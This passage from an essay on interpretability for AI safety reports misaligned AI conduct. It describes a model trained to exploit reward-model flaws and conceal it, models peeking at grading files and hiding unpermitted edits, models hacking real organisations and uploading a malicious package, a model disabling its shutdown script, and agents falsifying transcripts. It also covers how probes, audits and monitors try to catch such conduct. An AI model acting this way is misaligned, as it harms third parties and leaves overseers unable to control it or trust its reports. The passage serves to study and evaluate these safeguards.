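The descriptions often contain false statements. In one example, the model had read a couplet about a hungry rabbit, and the description quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the text. In another, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, so more training of this kind probably won't remove them.

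Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a verbalizer's descriptions of activations were more reliable about general themes than about names or quotations, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more often true. They established this by checking the descriptions against the text the model had read. That check does not work for claims about the model's private reasoning, and because the verbalizer is itself a full language model, it might infer a plausible motive instead of reading one from the activation. The researchers therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses and look for confirmation elsewhere.

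Another limit is that a full reading of a 10,000-token transcript would require about five million tokens of description, so the method is best suited to examining selected passages closely.

### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

A better test of such methods uses a model with a known hidden fault. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 such flaws. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them, such as by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so.

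An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the motive that connected these habits. With natural language autoencoders but no access to the training data, it succeeded in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without them, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoder features revealed individual habits, such as the one involving chocolate, but not their common cause.

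This is a clear improvement, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. If each attempt independently succeeds 12% of the time, running the agent ten times gives a 72% chance of at least one success, but an auditor of a real model would not know which of the ten reports was right.

The descriptions gave no further benefit when the agent could search the data from the first stage of training. That data contained the invented documents, and the agent often found them by searching for "reward model". The benefit also depended on the layer, since descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer covered particular habits but did not mention reward models. The test used a single model with an artificial fault, so the success rate may be quite different for misalignment that arises by accident.

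### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used evidence from Mythos Preview's internals to find and investigate suspicious training episodes. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes one in which the model searched the computer for files about how its work would be graded, and found them. A feature for "strategic manipulation" was active during the search. In another, a bug left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it erased their contents instead. The result was acceptable, but a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while the model considered emptying the files. Rewarding such an episode might teach a model to disregard restrictions, even though the scenario's designers had caused the problem.

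An active feature for wrongdoing may show only that the model represents an action as wrong, and the feature can make that action more or less likely. Anthropic's investigation of destructive actions by early versions of the model found that features related to rule-breaking made these actions more likely in some contexts and prevented them in others, perhaps by making the violation more noticeable. Activity along directions for positive emotions rose before destructive actions and made them more likely, while activity along directions for negative emotions made them less likely.

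In rare cases, early versions also tried to hide what they had done. Huang quotes the card's account of one that found a way to edit files without permission and then kept the edits out of the change history. Features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active alongside the relevant reasoning. These features supported the interpretation that the model was hiding its edits, which the researchers could have reached from its behaviour alone.

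According to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, the card also estimates that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. This estimate qualifies Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model to date.

Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems that these features had revealed, though it does not say how many. There is less evidence that the findings influenced the release. Anthropic carried out a 24-hour alignment review before allowing wide internal use, and the model passed. The company then limited the outside release to selected partners, but it attributes that decision to the model's hacking ability. It also released a later model, Claude Mythos 5, even though that model sometimes took reckless actions too and Anthropic reported that its activations indicated awareness of breaking the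 rules.

### The inquiry into the cybersecurity incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity exercises. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Because the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that the targets were simulated, Anthropic attributed the attacks mainly to a mistaken belief. *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* doubted that written reasoning could establish what a model believed, and asked whether anyone had examined the models' activations.

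Anthropic's September assessment also covered a fourth incident and revised the earlier conclusion. It found biased reasoning, in which models explained away evidence that their targets were real, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public source of most Python software.

The strongest evidence for the new conclusion came from behavioural experiments. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion after only 1% of its actions. When the researchers replayed parts of the incident with more realistic evidence, the model acknowledged more often that the target might be real, but this didn't significantly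 change what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from pursuing the original route.

Anthropic also looked for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. The model explicitly called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), descriptions from a natural language autoencoder indicated that the surroundings were real, although the nearby text did not suggest this. Using a second method, which compares activations with those that typically precede a given word, Anthropic found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

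Both results are consistent with hidden doubt, but neither is strong evidence of it. The model had been reading the output of real websites, so its activations could contain signs of a real system even if the model hadn't concluded that the system was real. The autoencoder could also have produced a detail that wasn't in the activations.

The researchers faced a similar problem when they questioned Mythos 5 at different points in the replayed incident. In 103 of 2,430 answers that called its actions harmless (4%), the descriptions repeatedly referred to rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the descriptions may only summarise the text.

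Another of the incidents involved an unnamed research model. The signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which this model said it would not attack a real target but carried on with its task. The researchers found no reliable signal in answers where it acknowledged that the target was real and stopped. But if this comparison used only the 15 remaining answers to the same question, there would be about a 50% chance of finding no signal in them even if it were equally common in both groups.

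Anthropic calls the evidence from Mythos 5's activations weakly suggestive and inconclusive by itself. It puts more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Its conclusion therefore rested mainly on other evidence, with some support from the activations.

They also played little part in the search for a cause. Anthropic had language models classify transcripts from training, and compared versions of Mythos 5 trained on different tasks. It found no single cause, but a version trained on more tasks that reward respecting boundaries showed less biased reasoning. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left such tasks out of the final model's training. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low",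 citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

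## Whether the gains should be credited to interpretability

Anthropic's inquiry into the break-ins used activations as supporting evidence. Activations play a larger role in the weapons cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and in Google's Gemini probes, where a score computed from them helps decide which conversations to stop. Yet neither probe depends on an understanding of how the model works. Researchers disagree about whether such probes count as successes for interpretability. If they do, a working probe is an argument for funding research into how models work internally; otherwise, it is only an argument for more probes.

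### Narrow and broad meanings

On a narrow view, interpretability deserves credit for a safety gain only if the gain depends on a discovery about how the model works. This fits some strict definitions of the field. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as explaining neural networks by uncovering their causal mechanisms. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) calls for explanations that concern the model itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace causes to effects and are falsifiable.

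On a broad view, any useful reading of a model's activations qualifies, even if nobody learns anything from it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, separates two questions that the broad view runs together. One is whether a method uses the model's internals, and the other is whether its purpose is to understand the model's behaviour. Together they give four categories:

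| | To understand or explain behaviour | For another purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses internals** | Mechanistic interpretability, such as testing what the scam feature does | "Model internals", such as a misuse probe |
| **Doesn't use internals** | Black-box interpretability, such as reading a model's written reasoning | Standard machine learning, such as fine-tuning a text monitor |

The team used to work only on mechanistic interpretability and now accepts anything except standard machine learning, but it hasn't broadened its definition of interpretability to match. It classifies misuse probes under model internals, along with the steering that suppressed test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. János Kramár and Josh Engels, who co-wrote the post, also led the paper on the Gemini probes, so the classification isn't an attempt by rivals to withhold credit.

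Suppose a developer collects 10,000 labelled prompts, records the model's activations at one layer, fits a logistic regression and deploys the probe without looking at its weights. On the broad view this is a success for interpretability, but on the narrow view it isn't, because the developer chose the concept in advance and didn't learn whether or how the model uses it. The developer learned only that the layer contains enough information to separate the two kinds of prompt.

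Both views have trouble with borderline cases. The linear probes, the retrained last layer and the text monitors in Anthropic's 2025 experiments all classify from activations, so anyone who credits interpretability with the linear probes needs a reason not to credit it with the text monitors too. The obvious distinction is that the probes use activations from the model they protect, but that would exclude Rakuten's filter, which uses a separate Llama model and is the clearest case of discovered features being used in a product.

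The narrow view can also overlook discoveries that improve a detector without becoming part of it. For example, a feature for question marks exposed a flaw in DeepMind's training data. Findings about which layers hold abstract concepts also help developers decide where to attach a probe, though they could find a good layer by trying several.

It makes more sense to credit each gain to the method that produced it than to interpretability as a whole. A working misuse probe is evidence for using activations, but it lends little support to sparse autoencoders, and even less to the hope of explaining a whole model. Similarly, the negative results on using sparse autoencoder features as detectors are not evidence against probes.

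### Four tests of a safety gain

Before anyone can take credit, there has to be a gain. A promising result can fall short of one in several ways, which suggests four tests:

1. The method runs in a real product.
2. It beats the best method that doesn't look inside the model, at equal cost.
3. Outsiders have checked it.
4. Harm has fallen, and not only the error rate on a benchmark.

Real use matters because test sets leave out much of what makes deployment hard. Attackers adapt, real harm is rare enough for false alarms to outnumber it, and faulty serving software can give a probe the wrong inputs. A shadow deployment measures false alarms on real traffic, but it doesn't prevent any harm.

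The comparison with other methods shows whether looking inside was necessary. Google DeepMind's team gives an example from its own work on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished, which looks like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it seemed confused about which instruction came first. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. They never needed to examine an activation. (Some of OpenAI's Codex models still resisted occasionally with the same instruction, as the research group Palisade found later.)

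The comparison has to include computation because a probe that uses little of it can be worth having even if it is less accurate. Suppose a text monitor detects 90% of harmful conversations and adds 25% to the computation for each conversation it reads, while a probe detects 70% and adds 0.1%. The text monitor is better if computation is unlimited, but if monitoring can add only 0.1% to total computation, the text monitor could read only one conversation in 250 and would catch about 0.4% of the harmful ones. A fair comparison would also give both methods the same labelled examples.

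*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability by comparing it with black-box methods. Research on internals carries overhead that those methods don't have, so the comparison selects work for meeting the standard, not for producing understanding. That is a reasonable objection to using such comparisons to decide which research to fund, but it doesn't help a developer who has to choose a safeguard now. However, if models stop writing down their reasoning, monitors that depend on it will get worse, and a probe that performs worse today could become the better choice.

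Outside checks are necessary because developers choose their own test data, thresholds and baselines, often with a product to sell, and even honest choices can favor their method. Preventative steering, for instance, looked much less effective in an outside audit than in its developers' own experiments, though the settings differed. For an outside check, someone else has to run the method or at least see the raw data, not just read the company's system card. For a closed model, that requires the company's cooperation.

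The last test is needed because a method can improve a benchmark score without reducing harm. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Google DeepMind's team imagines a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own measures, but *Balancing Rigor and Utility* points out that the team doesn't explain how researchers would notice when a measure had stopped tracking the real goal.

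A fall in harm can be hard to observe. For scams, a company could show warnings to a random half of its users and compare how much money the two halves lose, but nobody can do that for biological weapons. If attacks happened about once in ten years without a safeguard, there would be a 90% chance of seeing none in a given year. Halving the risk would raise that chance to only 95%, so a year without attacks is almost no evidence that the safeguard works. For rare catastrophes, the best substitute is evidence from people who have tried hard to break the safeguard. Even if the safeguard holds, an attacker whom one company blocks may use another company's model.

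A convincing explanation doesn't settle any of these questions. Fazl Barez, Tony Wu and colleagues propose five criteria for explanations in a survey described in the University of Oxford's *Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer* (2026). The criteria are how accurately an explanation identifies the processes behind a behaviour, how completely it covers them, whether the findings stay consistent, whether tests can verify them and how easily people can understand them. An explanation could do well on all five without preventing any harm. The researchers stress that understanding how models work is not a solution to AI safety on its own.

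### The case for understanding models and the case against

Dario Amodei argued in April 2025 that many of AI's risks come from not knowing how models work. Developers who can only watch a model's behaviour can't rule out deception, because a deceptive model would behave well when questioned. Amodei compares relying on behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Developers also find jailbreaks only by trying them. If they could look inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has.

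Amodei acknowledged that there was still a gap between theory and practical value, but he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He saw this as urgent because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He supported controls on chip exports to China partly because a lead of a year or two might give interpretability time to mature.

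As of December 2026, the published results fall well short of that goal. Without access to the training data, even the best auditing agent usually failed to find the fault planted in Claude Haiku 3.5. No one has come close to blocking every jailbreak.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), published a month after Amodei's essay, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott say they think mechanistic interpretability is itself a mistaken goal. They expect large neural networks to resist such detailed analysis, as the weather does; meteorologists don't predict it by tracing every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can grasp might be a paragraph long. They argue that if an explanation that short captured the model's behaviour, a far simpler model could probably do the same work. Summaries also tend to leave out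 rare cases, where the risks often are.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that the field's methods have repeatedly looked promising and then disappointed, and they call the returns so far "roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a model's decision, but a 2020 study found that the maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of its Chinchilla model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

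But they do recommend one way of using a model's internals, representation engineering, which reads and alters patterns of activity across many neurons without first explaining how these arise. Probes, persona vectors and circuit breakers all fit that description. So two of interpretability's best-known critics support it under the broad definition. They also use Amodei's medical comparison to support their own approach, pointing out that a real MRI scan shows which regions of the brain are active but can't trace a thought neuron by neuron.

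The argument that terabytes of model can't be summarised in a paragraph is weaker than it looks, because investigators rarely need to summarise the whole model. They usually have a specific question, such as why an agent deleted a file, and a paragraph may be enough to answer it. The argument about rare cases is harder to answer. Google DeepMind's team believes that models have some legible structure, which contains the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that researchers have made little progress on. If a dangerous behaviour comes from the messy part, a partial explanation will miss it without any sign that something is missing.

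Nick Cammarata of Goodfire is more hopeful, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. In one image model, almost none of the last layer's neurons had seemed interpretable, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis, and Goodfire sells interpretability tools.

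Even if Cammarata is right, readable neurons won't necessarily make better safeguards. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons selected without labels are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team explains why it gave this up. It was disappointed with the progress of such work, including its own, and most existing techniques struggled with large models, long reasoning and agents. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast.

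The team learned how easily researchers can fool themselves from its work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them and judged new designs mainly by how accurately they could reconstruct activations from a few features. Perfect reconstruction would have been very useful, but nobody knew how useful a slightly smaller error was. The team learned far more from practical tasks such as detecting harmful requests. It still considers autoencoders a powerful way to find things nobody was looking for.

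The team now starts with a safety goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently in tests, and picks a task on current models that measures progress towards it. Researchers try the simplest methods first, including prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning. They spend about two weeks on open-ended exploration before checking whether it is productive. Complete reverse-engineering remains "one bet among several" and should be judged by its results on the same kinds of task.

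The team's main example is Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team credits interpretability researchers with repairing a broken evaluation, though it doesn't classify their method as interpretability. The team says the best steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and that the researchers' understanding of the model was highly incomplete. It is therefore crediting the researchers' skill at working with model internals rather than any explanation they discovered.

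One commenter on the post objected that nobody could have justified Newton's or Darwin's work in advance by its practical uses, and that planning for results within ten years steers people away from fundamental science. Another replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights and wants some researchers to keep doing it. But the team suspects that researchers do too much of it because many find it the most appealing kind of work.

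Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misalignment that models don't put into words and trace unwanted behaviour to its causes, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

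DeepMind's team had stressed interpretability's disappointing results, whereas Lindsey stresses the growing need for it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers also have to explain serious incidents, which often means finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

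These are good reasons to want a method that reads activations, but they aren't evidence that one works. In the inquiry into the cybersecurity incidents, which Lindsey cites as an example of the team's work, Anthropic considered the evidence from activations inconclusive by itself. The new priorities are still compatible with Amodei's goal, since a monitor for unspoken misalignment would help to detect model problems. But Amodei hoped for a scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and the team now works on particular problems with the partial understanding it has.

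### Outside reviews

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, is cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (UK AISI, 2026), published on December 2, defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. It warns that many monitoring techniques are new, with poorly understood limits, and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops. The institute had made the same case in May in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report informed by interviews with experts. The warning supports research into activations as an additional source of evidence, but it also gives developers a reason not to depend on any single source, including activations.

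METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments. METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and reviewed the February draft and then a revised version in March. In October, METR reviewed the section on misalignment in Anthropic's August Risk Report, which rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's doubts about the methodology.

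METR's best guess in October was that Anthropic's rating was correct, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

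METR was assessing Anthropic's whole argument, so its verdict isn't specifically about the methods that read activations. But if interpretability could already detect most model problems, METR would have had a better reason for confidence than the models' limited abilities, which will provide less assurance as models improve.

Outsiders had even less information after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it couldn't rule out that it had missed better forgeries. It also couldn't query the main model involved. Its 91-page report doesn't contain the words "activation"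 or "interpretability".

Henry sees the incident as a reason to read what models compute, since an agent can edit its transcript. OpenAI says the monitor it now uses to read agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the monitor wasn't running at the time. If that is right, the simpler remedy of reading the agents' text would have been enough. The outside investigators didn't have the model's activations, so they couldn't test whether a probe would have raised the alarm sooner.
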